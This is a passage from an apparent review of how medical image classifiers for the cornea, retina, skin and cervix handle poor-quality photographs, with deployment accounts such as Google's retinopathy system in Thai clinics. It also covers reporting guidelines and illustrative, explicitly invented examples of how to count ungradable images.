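The interval for partly covered corneas includes 33.3%, so the classifier may have done no better than guessing on them. The gap between these and the overexposed photographs is too large for sampling variation alone to explain, but the order of neighbouring rows in the table could easily change in a larger sample.

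Across all five defects, the AUC fell from 0.973 to 0.849 for keratitis, from 0.979 to 0.806 for other abnormalities, and from 0.975 to 0.644 for normal corneas. In poor photographs, the classifier was therefore worst at recognising healthy eyes. A self-screening app would have to do this often, since most of its users would probably be healthy.

The definitions could include many readable photographs. If an eyelid hides a quarter of the cornea, the visible part can be enough to show an ulcer but not to rule one out. Nobody recorded which of the 300 photographs an expert could diagnose, so the number the classifier should have refused is unknown.

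On new photographs from the hospital that supplied the training images, the filter had a false acceptance rate of 3.6% and a false rejection rate of 3.7%, assuming every low-quality photograph should be rejected. About half of the photographs in that test were of low quality, compared with 84% in a set taken at a second hospital with another brand of phone. If the filter's error rates were the same on the second set, about one in six of the photographs it accepted would be of low quality. A newer filter by Ong, Lu and colleagues (2026) grades slit-lamp photographs of infected corneas.

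### A retinal model that lost less accuracy

Large pretrained networks may be more robust to poor images. In *Is Dataset Quality Still a Concern in Diagnosis Using Large Foundation Model?*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2024) tested RETFound, a network pretrained on 1.6 million unlabelled retinal images. They then trained it to grade retinopathy on 80% of the good photographs in EyeQ. Its AUC was 0.865 on the remaining good photographs, 0.851 on "usable" ones and 0.803 on "reject" ones.

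This drop is much smaller than that of the wide-field classifiers. ResNet, a smaller conventional network, scored higher than RETFound on the good photographs, but its score dropped more as quality fell. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to RETFound's size and its pretraining, which included images of varying quality. RETFound had already seen many poor images, without labels, before the last stage of training, which used only clean ones.

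Unlabelled poor images might be a useful compromise. A network can learn from them what blur looks like without learning which diagnosis to give for it. But blur would still become familiar, so a detector of unfamiliar images might not flag blurred ones. Lin and colleagues tested neither idea, and they compared only two networks, which differ in many ways besides pretraining.

Contrary to the average trend, RETFound's AUC for the most severe grade of retinopathy rose as image quality fell. Severe retinopathy can cause bleeding inside the eye, which clouds the photograph, so in some cases the cloudiness may be a sign of the disease. The network could then be using real evidence of disease to correctly classify an image that a quality filter would reject.

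The glaucoma results were similarly surprising in a second dataset, iSee, where the low-quality photographs showed eyes with cataracts. RETFound's AUC for glaucoma was higher on these than on the good photographs. Lin and colleagues suggest that the network labels more cataract photographs as glaucoma because both conditions become more common with age. But labeling more photographs as glaucoma cannot by itself raise the AUC, which depends on whether the network ranks eyes with glaucoma above the others. The network would have to use something that distinguishes cataract patients with glaucoma from those without it, possibly age.

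### The same lesions at different qualities

All of these comparisons are limited because the good and poor photographs show different patients. If the patients with poor photographs have milder or more unusual disease, accuracy will fall for reasons unrelated to image quality.

Oloruntoba, Asghari-Jafarabadi and colleagues largely avoided this in *Assessment of image quality on the diagnostic performance of clinicians* (2025) by using 303 close-up images of 101 skin lesions, an average of three per lesion. The images were low quality, high quality, or "enhanced" by software to bring out detail in dark and bright areas. Eighteen dermatology clinicians and a neural network diagnosed the lesions from these images.

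The clinicians did best on high-quality images, where they were right 70.2% of the time when choosing between two categories and 51.5% when choosing among several. With two categories, the network matched the clinicians on high-quality images but did worse than they did on low-quality and enhanced ones. With several categories, it beat them on high-quality images.

The clinicians' lead on low-quality images suggests that some of these images were still readable, as did the cornea specialists' lead over a computer on blurred photographs. The results on enhanced images show a risk of using software to fix quality, since processing that makes a picture look clearer can also make it less like the images a network was trained on.

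The clinicians also stated their confidence and how they would manage each lesion. Comparing only the diagnoses leaves out part of how clinicians handle a poor image, because they can ask for another photograph or a biopsy when they have doubts.

### Rejection across eight retinal cameras

*Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras* (Srinivasan, Surya and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to measuring false acceptance. It compared a retinopathy algorithm with human graders on 19,408 photographs from Thailand's national screening programme, taken with eight types of camera. Retinal specialists had judged 4,057 of the photographs (20.9%) ungradable.

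The paper lists sensitivity and specificity for "ungradable images" without clearly stating what counts as a positive result. The numbers are consistent with the share of ungradable images that the algorithm flagged as ungradable. For the Nidek camera, for example, the reported 39.6% matches 330 of 834 ungradable images, and the published confidence interval is as wide as expected for a sample of that size.

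On this reading, the algorithm's false acceptance rate ranged from 3.6% to 60.4% across cameras, while its false rejection rate never exceeded 1.3%. Weighted by the number of images, the algorithm accepted about a quarter of the ungradable photographs and the human graders accepted about 44%. For five of the cameras, the width of the interval fits the image count of a different camera, so some rates may be listed under the wrong camera, though this would barely change the overall averages.

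The algorithm's sensitivity for retinopathy on gradable photographs varied far less, from 89.7% to 98.7%. A clinic that checked only this sensitivity for a new camera would have learned almost nothing about how many ungradable photographs the algorithm would accept.

In Srinivasan and colleagues' table, the algorithm flagged a smaller share of the ungradable images than the human graders did on two of the eight cameras, although they state that it outperformed the graders on all eight. On one camera, the graders flagged 88.0% and the algorithm 54.3%. On the other, the Nidek, the graders flagged 84.8% and the algorithm 39.6%, yet the Nidek also had the highest reported AUC for detecting ungradable images, 0.98. The algorithm may have ranked the Nidek photographs well but used a threshold that did not suit that camera. If so, a new threshold would fix the problem without retraining.

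The labels may have inflated the false acceptance rates. The researchers counted images as ungradable if the photograph of either eye was ungradable. If they gave both of a patient's photographs that label, some of the "ungradable" images were clear pictures of the other eye, and the algorithm was right to accept them.

### When defects go with better results

In one study of corneal photographs, two defects were associated with higher accuracy. Hanif, Prajna and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Impact of Image Quality on Deep Learning Classification*, tested a network that distinguishes fungal from bacterial corneal infections. They used 438 photographs of 164 patients at an Indian eye hospital. Graders checked each photograph for five defects: an eye turned to the side, an eyelid over the cornea, bad exposure, poor focus, and a reflection of the flash over the infected area.

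Poor focus, bad exposure and a turned eye made no significant difference to the model's performance. Its AUC was 0.90 on photographs with a reflection over the infection and 0.80 on those without. It was 0.93 on photographs with an eyelid over the cornea and 0.83 on those without.

Hanif and colleagues offer several explanations. A large infection is harder to photograph without a reflection on it, so photos with a reflection on the infection may show more severe cases, which are easier to classify. The reflection might reveal texture, because fungal infections tend to look dry and rough while bacterial ones look "soupy". Patients with fungal infections may arrive later and in more discomfort, which makes it harder to keep the eye open.

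There is also a statistical explanation. The researchers combined the network's fungal and bacterial scores into a single "micro-averaged" AUC, which is the chance that a score for a correct label beats a score for an incorrect one. Suppose a network ignores the picture and always gives "fungal" a high score and "bacterial" a low one. If a share $f$ of the infections is fungal, a randomly chosen correct label has the high score with probability $f$, and a randomly chosen incorrect label has the low score with probability $f$. Counting ties as half,

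$$\text{AUC}=f^2+\tfrac12\cdot 2f(1-f)=f$$

An ordinary AUC for such a network would be 0.5. This one equals the share of fungal infections, which was 85% in the whole test set:

| Photographs | Number | AUC of always answering "fungal" | Reported AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection over the infection | 156 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| No such reflection | 282 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Eyelid over the cornea | 33 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
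| No eyelid over the cornea | 405 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Out of focus | 68 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| In focus | 370 | 0.86 | 0.83 |

The comparison doesn't show that reflections help. The advantage of photographs with reflections is no larger than the difference in the share of fungal infections between the two groups, so a network that tends to predict "fungal" could produce it without classifying those photographs any better. The network did perform better than chance, with separate AUCs of 0.85 for fungal and 0.79 for bacterial infections.

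The mix of infections does not explain the eyelid result, since both groups were 85% fungal. But that result comes from 33 photographs, only five of which show bacterial infections, perhaps from fewer than five patients. Hanif and colleagues report that the network was right on all 17 photographs in which an eyelid was the only defect. At most five of those 17 showed bacterial infections, so a network that always answered "fungal" would have been right on at least 12.

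They also made heatmaps of the areas that most influenced the network. In 11 of the 17 photographs, this was the infected area. In three, the highlighted area appeared to lie entirely outside the cornea. The network may have used the redness of the surrounding eye, which tends to be milder in fungal infections, or the heatmaps may be wrong. If the network did use redness, it could also give a diagnosis for a photograph in which the lid completely covers the infection.

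The result conflicts less with the phone study than it seems to. Hanif and colleagues counted an eyelid as a defect if it hid a tenth of the infected area or one "clock hour" (a twelfth) of the cornea's edge, whereas the phone study required it to hide more than a fifth of the cornea. A trained photographer also took every picture in the Indian study, repeating the process until at least one was good, and the researchers acknowledge that few were truly poor. According to the review *Accuracy of artificial intelligence model for infectious keratitis classification*, many studies in this field leave out poor-quality images or include only a few. One would therefore expect the published results to show mild defects with little effect.

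### What a test of a finished model cannot show

All of these tests used models that were already trained. The wide-field classifiers, trained on good photographs, did badly on poor ones, but no version trained on poor photographs was given the same test. Such a version might have learned to read faint signs of disease, or only to give the most common diagnosis whenever a photograph was blurred. The 2021 comparison of cornea systems trained with and without low-quality images does vary the training, but it measures diagnosis and not whether the systems reject images.

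The results for thin patches and tears show that accuracy would be a poor way to distinguish those two outcomes. The classifier was right on 207 of the 317 poor photographs from Inner Mongolia, or 65.3%. A classifier that labeled them all "no defect" would be right on 272, or 85.8%, but would miss all 45 cases. A developer who retrained on poor photographs and saw accuracy rise by 20 points might believe that the model had learned to read them, even if it had only learned to label them all "no defect".

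AUC is harder to inflate in this way, since giving the same answer for every image scores 0.5, while the actual classifier scored 0.635. Like accuracy, though, AUC does not measure refusal.

The tests also include almost no off-target images. Images of a turned eye or a half-closed lid still show part of the right structure, and none of the studies tested photographs of a different structure, such as an ear.

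### An illustrative design with four training sets

The following experiment is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. It would separate the effect of poor images from the effect of their labels. All four training sets contain 24,000 images, so that no model benefits from having more:

- **Clean:** 24,000 good images.
- **Readable:** 22,000 good images and 2,000 that are poor but readable.
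- **Guess:** 20,000 good images, the same 2,000 poor but readable ones, and 2,000 unreadable ones labelled with the patient's diagnosis.
- **Refuse:** the same 24,000 images as in the "guess" set, but with the unreadable ones labelled "reject".

Several experts who don't know the diagnosis would judge whether each poor image is good enough to check for the disease. The diagnosis for an unreadable image would come from a sharp retake or another test. The researchers would then train the same network on each set several times, from different random starting points, to measure how much the results vary by chance.

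They would test every model on four groups of images from new patients: good, poor but readable, unreadable, and off-target. Before the test, they would set each model's confidence threshold on a separate batch of good images so that the model refuses 5% of them. The "refuse" model would keep its reject output, so a high reject score would automatically lower the score of every diagnosis.

The results might look like this:

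| Training set | Good images refused | Poor but readable images refused | Unreadable images accepted | Off-target images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 5% | 35% | 40% | 30% |
| Readable | 5% | 12% | 50% | 30% |
| Guess | 5% | 10% | 90% | 30% |
| Refuse | 5% | 15% | 10% | 25% |

With these numbers, adding unreadable images with diagnostic labels to the training set would raise the false acceptance rate for new unreadable images from 50% to 90%. Keeping those images but changing their labels would lower the rate to 10%, though the model would also refuse a few more readable images. If the "readable" and "guess" models accepted about the same share of unreadable images, the worry about such training would be unfounded, at least for that network and disease.

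The last column would show whether a model that learns to reject blurred images also rejects pictures of the wrong thing. For the two groups of acceptable images, the researchers should also report accuracy on the images the model accepts, since it could reject few images and still misdiagnose many.

With 400 unreadable test images from different patients, a false acceptance rate near 50% would be accurate to within about five percentage points. The researchers should count "healthy" and "diseased" answers separately among the acceptances, because calling an unreadable image healthy can end a patient's care. They should also repeat the experiment with different disease rates among the unreadable training images, such as 6% and 25%. The loss calculation predicts confident answers at the lower rate and more refusals at the higher one, so an experiment at only one rate could support either conclusion.

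### What reporting guidelines ask for

*Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) sets out CONSORT-AI, a checklist of what researchers should include in papers on randomised trials of AI systems. Under CONSORT-AI, researchers should state which input data they included and excluded, and describe how they assessed and handled poor-quality inputs. According to the checklist's explanation, they should also report any minimum standard for inputs and what happened to a patient's care when an input didn't meet it.

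Under SPIRIT-AI, a companion checklist for trial plans, researchers should decide this in advance. According to *Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, the plan should specify the minimum standard for inputs and the procedure for those that do not meet it. It should give the same information for the comparison group where relevant, because a poor scan can also mislead a radiologist.

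These items would show whether a trial discarded the images that were hardest for its system. But a trial report can satisfy the CONSORT-AI item by stating that staff removed poor images, how many they removed and what happened to the patients. The item does not require trials to report accuracy at each quality level or a false acceptance rate.

Many trials do not describe how they handled poor-quality inputs. Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues (2024), in *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions*, checked 65 trials and found that 63% complied with the reporting item on such inputs. They counted "not applicable" as compliance, so the share that described their handling may be lower. *Reporting Quality of AI Intervention in Randomized Controlled Trials in Primary Care* also found a consistent lack of information about input data. *Reporting Gaps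 and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* found that none of the reports to which the item applied had addressed it.

Most of the tests at separate quality levels are not randomised trials, so CONSORT-AI does not cover them. STARD-AI is the checklist for studies of diagnostic accuracy. Its protocol, *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies*, states that the general STARD checklist from 2015 does not address the problems specific to AI, and describes how experts would choose the new items. The protocol does not include the final requirements, so it does not specify what a study must report about poor images.

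The *TRIPOD+AI statement* is a 27-item reporting checklist for studies that develop or test prediction models, including diagnostic models. *A systematic review of machine learning-based prognostic models for acute pancreatitis* checked 30 studies against it, and only three described how a clinic should handle poor-quality or missing data when using the model.

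## Observations from clinics and screening programmes

The share of bad images that a diagnostic model receives depends on a clinic's cameras, staff and patients. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence*, a scoping review of AI systems already in use, reports that 3% to 24% of retinal screening images were ungradable in three studies. The rate also depends on who or what grades the images. In a fourth study, an algorithm classified 36% of images as ungradable, while the ophthalmologist classified 16% as ungradable.

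Some images are poor because of the patient's eye rather than the photographer. In *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, a field study from India, human graders called 50 of 686 eyes (7.3%) ungradable. Of those 50 eyes, 21 had cataracts, which cloud the lens and will also cloud a second photograph.

Photographs that patients take of their own skin are often worse. Jeong, Henao and colleagues (2023), in *Image Quality Assessment using Convolutional Neural Network in Clinical Skin Images*, say that up to 50% of patients send poorly lit, off-centre or blurry pictures. In one test set of 300 patient photographs, the quality filter they built wrongly accepted 20% of the bad photographs and wrongly rejected 17% of the good ones. Because good photographs were much more common, 55% of the pictures it rejected were good. These results imply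 that only about 15% of the photographs in the set were bad, a lower share than the 50% figure suggests.

*Applying an AI Decision Support Device During Cervical Cancer Screening* reports that a device that analyses photographs of the cervix rejected 17.5% of pictures in Uganda and 2.6% in Bangladesh. The researchers attribute the higher rate in Uganda to weaker preparation and supervision of staff, and the rejection rate fell after extra training.

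### Google's retinopathy system in Thai clinics

*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020) is the best-known account of a model that rejected too many images. Beede, Baylor and colleagues watched and interviewed nurses in 11 Thai clinics that were using Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy. The nurses had been sending photographs to a specialist elsewhere and waiting up to 10 weeks for a result, while the system could in principle produce one within 10 minutes.

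Google trained a medical AI model on high-quality scans and designed it to reject any image below a quality threshold. *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that the model rejected more than a fifth of the images in practice. The nurses taking them were scanning dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light.

Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for anyone without a car or paid time off. Nurses sometimes spent time retaking or editing a photograph to get it accepted. They were especially frustrated when they thought a rejected photograph showed a healthy eye. They may have been right, but seeing no disease in a blurred photograph does not show that the photograph is readable.

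The share of patients affected was probably higher than the share of images rejected. With one photograph per eye and a fifth of the photographs rejected, between 20% and 40% of patients would have at least one rejection, depending on how often both of a patient's photographs are rejected.

Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists, and aimed to screen 60% of those patients each year. If it met that goal and even a fifth of the people screened needed a specialist visit because of poor image quality, that would mean 540,000 visits a year, or 2,700 for each specialist.

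### What changed afterwards

Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, reports that the protocol initially sent every patient with an ungradable image to an ophthalmologist. During the research, the team changed this so that eye specialists reviewed ungradable images alongside the patient's medical records. The model could keep its strict threshold because a specialist now reviewed each rejected image before any travel by the patient.

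Beede also argues that developers need to train AI systems to handle variations such as poor lighting. Google's *5 myths about medical AI, debunked*, a list of lessons from later deployments, likewise recommends training data whose quality reflects real conditions, and monitoring after launch. Neither piece specifies how to label an unreadable training image. A developer could follow the advice by adding poor but readable photographs, or by adding unreadable ones with a diagnosis attached. According to the loss calculation, these two choices should produce models that behave very differently.

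Google's tool has since spread widely. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, checked a random sample of 4,537 patients from more than 600,000 and found a sensitivity of 97.0% and a specificity of 96.4% for severe or worse retinopathy. These figures measure diagnostic accuracy, so they don't show whether the tool now accepts the right images.

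### What was wrong with the patients

Follow-up records give a rough idea of how useful it is to reject an image. *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland*, an older study, traced 3,567 people whose first screening photographs were ungradable. At their next screening, 61.6% had no retinopathy, 10.0% had it, and 28.4% had ungradable photographs again. Most therefore had no retinopathy to find, which supports the nurses' complaint, but more than a quarter still had no result after another round of photographs.

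A programme for American Indians and Alaska Natives found more disease. *Prevalence of diabetic retinopathy and diabetic macular edema* looked up the later diagnoses of 799 patients who had an ungradable image and then a full eye examination within a year. At least 3.2% had severe or proliferative retinopathy, the two most advanced stages. If the diagnosis codes do not overlap, about a third had some form of retinopathy, mostly recorded without a severity. The researchers conclude that sight-threatening disease was not substantially more common among patients with ungradable images. This pattern is milder than the one in the EyeQ grades, but the 799 include only patients who came for the examination.

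Given these rates, training on such images could be safe for one definition of disease and harmful for another. If a developer used unreadable photographs from the American programme, labelled with the later diagnoses, a model for any retinopathy would tend towards "healthy" with about 66% confidence on such images, and a 90% threshold would reject them. A model for severe disease only would tend towards "no severe disease" with up to 97% confidence, and the same threshold would accept them.

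### People accept unreadable images too

Human graders also accept some images they should reject, so it would be unfair to judge a model against graders who never make that mistake. In the Kenyan study, *The diagnostic accuracy of diabetes retinopathy screening by ophthalmic clinical officers*, the first-level graders were nurses and clinical officers with basic training in retinopathy. They graded 46 of the 105 images that the retina specialist had called ungradable, and recorded 34 of those 46 as free of retinopathy. By the specialist's standard, their false acceptance rate was 44%, about the same as the human graders' rate in the Thai comparison of retinal cameras.

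A county ophthalmologist also graded 30 of the 46 images, so some of them may have been readable. The clearer cases are 14 images that a first-level grader graded although both the specialist and the ophthalmologist called them ungradable.

The grades give reason for doubt. The first-level graders found no retinopathy in 74% of the 46 images, close to the 72% they found among all the images they graded. Graders who could read the photographs perfectly well would produce this result, but so would graders who tended to write "no retinopathy" whenever they saw no lesion. The county ophthalmologist graded 34 of the 105 images the specialist rejected, most of which were among the 46, and recorded only 12 as free of retinopathy (another 8 have no recorded stage).

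Labels like these can easily enter a training set. A developer might take the first-level grades as the truth and delete every image marked "ungradable" to try to remove the bad ones. From the specialist's 105 images, that step would delete 54 and keep the 46 that had received a grade, about three-quarters of them labelled healthy. Nothing in the file would distinguish those 46 from good photographs. The proportions would differ elsewhere, but any programme whose graders sometimes pass unreadable images will produce some training examples like these.

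### Three ways to count an ungradable image

The Kenyan accuracy figures exclude ungradable images, so the 34 "no retinopathy" results do not affect the first-level graders' measured accuracy. Luo and Wang (2026), in *Performance and Clinical Utility of Deep Learning*, reviewed 14 studies of AI systems for age-related macular degeneration, a disease of the central retina. Most also excluded ungradable images, but one counted them as referrals and another treated them as a separate class.

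Luo and Wang warn that excluding ungradable images can inflate apparent performance, while counting them as referrals raises sensitivity and may lower specificity. Their pooled sensitivity of 91% and specificity of 93% therefore describe mainly patients whose photographs were clear enough to grade. They planned to compare studies by how they handled ungradable images, but their main subgroup table has no such comparison, and it could have shown little because there were only two exceptions to exclusion.

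An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose 1,000 people attend screening and 100 have the disease. Experts call 150 photographs ungradable, 25 of them from people with the disease. Among the 850 readable photographs, a system finds 69 of 75 cases and clears 713 of 775 healthy people. Now compare a version that rejects all 150 ungradable photographs with one that calls all 150 healthy:

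| Policy | Rejects all 150 (sensitivity / specificity) | Calls all 150 healthy (sensitivity / specificity) |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude images that experts call ungradable | 92% / 92% | 92% / 92% |
| Count each rejection by the system as a referral | 94% / 79% | 69% / 93% |
| Report rejections separately | 92% / 92%, with 150 people given no result | 69% / 93%, with nobody left without a result |

Exclusion makes the two versions look identical, although 25 people with the disease are sent home under the second based on photographs that show nothing. It is the most common of the three policies and the worst for studying wrongful acceptance.

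Counting rejections as referrals shows the difference, and it fairly describes a clinic that refers everyone with a rejected image. In the example, such a clinic would send 281 people to a specialist instead of 131. The count is not fair if the clinic does something else with rejected images, as the Thai clinics did after the protocol changed. The 94% sensitivity also credits the system with 25 cases that it did not detect.

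Reporting rejections as a separate outcome keeps the most information, if researchers also report how many expert-rejected images the system accepted. Readers can then work out the other figures for any clinic. However, this makes systems harder to rank, because there is no longer a single pair of numbers to compare.

Excluding poor-quality images remains common in studies of conditions other than macular degeneration. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* cites a review in which about 31 retinopathy studies had left ungradable images out of their results. *Mobile AI-Assisted Oral Lesion Triage for Community Oral Cancer Screening*, a recent field study, analysed only interpretable images, dropping those still inadequate after repeated attempts.

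### Deployed systems with a quality outcome

IDx-DR, a retinopathy system for primary care, gives no retinopathy result if the quality of a patient's photographs is too low. It needs four photographs per patient, two centred on the macula and two on the optic disc. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial of IDx-DR on 900 people with diabetes and no history of retinopathy. The system became the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the US Food and Drug Administration authorised.

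*Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* reports on 1,716 patients. Staff could not obtain all four photographs for 133 of them. IDx-DR classed the images of another 438 as unanalysable, which is 28% of those who had all four, so only two-thirds of the patients got a result.

The same study ran a second system, RetCAD, on the patients who had any photographs. RetCAD recommended excluding eyes from 120 patients because of image quality, but it also gave each of these patients a score. If the clinic's software displays only the score, the clinic is in effect accepting the images. The counts alone do not show whether IDx-DR was too strict or RetCAD too lenient.

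*Real-world evaluation of smartphone-based artificial intelligence to screen for diabetic retinopathy*, a study from Dominica, evaluates a system that has no ungradable category. The system prompts the user to retake a poor photograph but grades every image. The researchers did not use the prompt during the study, and they excluded patients if a human grader had called both eyes ungradable. The results therefore omit the grades that would show what the system does with unreadable images.

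The Indian field study compared the algorithm's judgements of which eyes were gradable with those of human graders. The algorithm called 682 of the 686 eyes gradable. It accepted 46 of the 50 eyes that human graders had rejected, a false acceptance rate of 92%. These included all 21 of the rejected eyes with cataracts. Those patients might have benefited from a referral whatever the state of their retinas, and rejecting their images could have prompted one.

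### A Spanish programme with separate scores for quality and disease

*Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence* (Pinto, Olazarán and colleagues, 2025) describes a more carefully designed system, NaIA-RD, which has helped general practitioners at a hospital in Navarre screen retinal photographs since July 2020. One network identifies the standard views of the eye, another classifies the central view as gradable or ungradable (at least 80% of the retina must be visible), and a third checks for retinopathy. The system proposes a referral if it finds disease or if the central view is ungradable.

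The disease network runs on every photograph, including those the quality network rejects. Pinto and colleagues explain that one visible haemorrhage in a poor photograph is enough for a positive result. They acknowledge that the disease network can also return a negative result when the retina is barely visible. A negative result does not clear the patient if the quality network has rejected the photograph.

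The training labels could plausibly explain the negative result on a barely visible retina. Pinto and colleagues labelled the hospital's own training images by visible signs of disease, and the disease network's training set included the images used to train the quality network, some of which were ungradable. A photograph too dark to show any signs would presumably have been labelled "non-referable". The team did not train a version without such images, so this explanation is unproven.

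It is uncertain how well the quality network protects patients. On the EyeQ photographs, it wrongly accepted 13% of the unreadable images and wrongly rejected 14% of the others. On a Chinese dataset, it accepted none of the unreadable images but rejected 38% of the readable ones. In a test on the hospital's own patients, it caught only about half of the ungradable eyes, but there were just 15 of them (95% confidence interval for the share caught, 27% to 80%).

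The share of the hospital's cases that the quality network classified as ungradable rose from 12.2% in 2019 to 20.9% in 2021, then fell to 7% in 2023. The system's referral proposals rose to about 35% of cases in 2020 and 2021, but the doctors did not refer more patients. Pinto and colleagues infer that the doctors lowered their standards and looked for disease in photographs they would once have called ungradable. They regard this as a normal adaptation, possibly to the pandemic, and say it spared the ophthalmologists extra work. It may also have led the doctors to miss some disease. An ophthalmologist later reviewed 328 of the referral proposals that the doctors had overruled and agreed with the system on 93% of them. The doctors had graded all 328 cases as mild retinopathy, so the review did not cover poor photographs that they had passed as healthy.

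### Why clinic records cannot identify the cause

Records like these can show how often bad images arrive, how much work a rejection creates and which patients are harmed. They are much weaker evidence of wrongful acceptance, because an accepted image usually gets no second look. In Navarre, the doctors overruled only 180 of the system's proposals not to refer. Ophthalmologists found some of these cases ungradable (the paper gives 29, although its categories add up to more than 180). Those were probably wrongful acceptances, but they would have looked like correct results if the doctors had accepted the photographs too.

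Confirming that a model wrongly accepted an image does not establish why. The Indian algorithm may have accepted 46 ungradable eyes because its developers trained it on similar photographs labelled with ordinary diagnoses. A lenient quality threshold would produce the same result, and so would a quality filter trained without images of eyes with cataracts. Distinguishing these explanations would require the list of training images and a second version of the model, trained without the unreadable images and run on the same 50 eyes.

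*Independent Evaluation of a Commercial AI Software for Incidental Findings* reports a test of commercial software that looks for blood clots in lung scans. The researchers could not find out why the software had rejected 34 images. They write that finding out would take extensive studies and proprietary information from the manufacturers. Clinics rarely have access to such studies or information.
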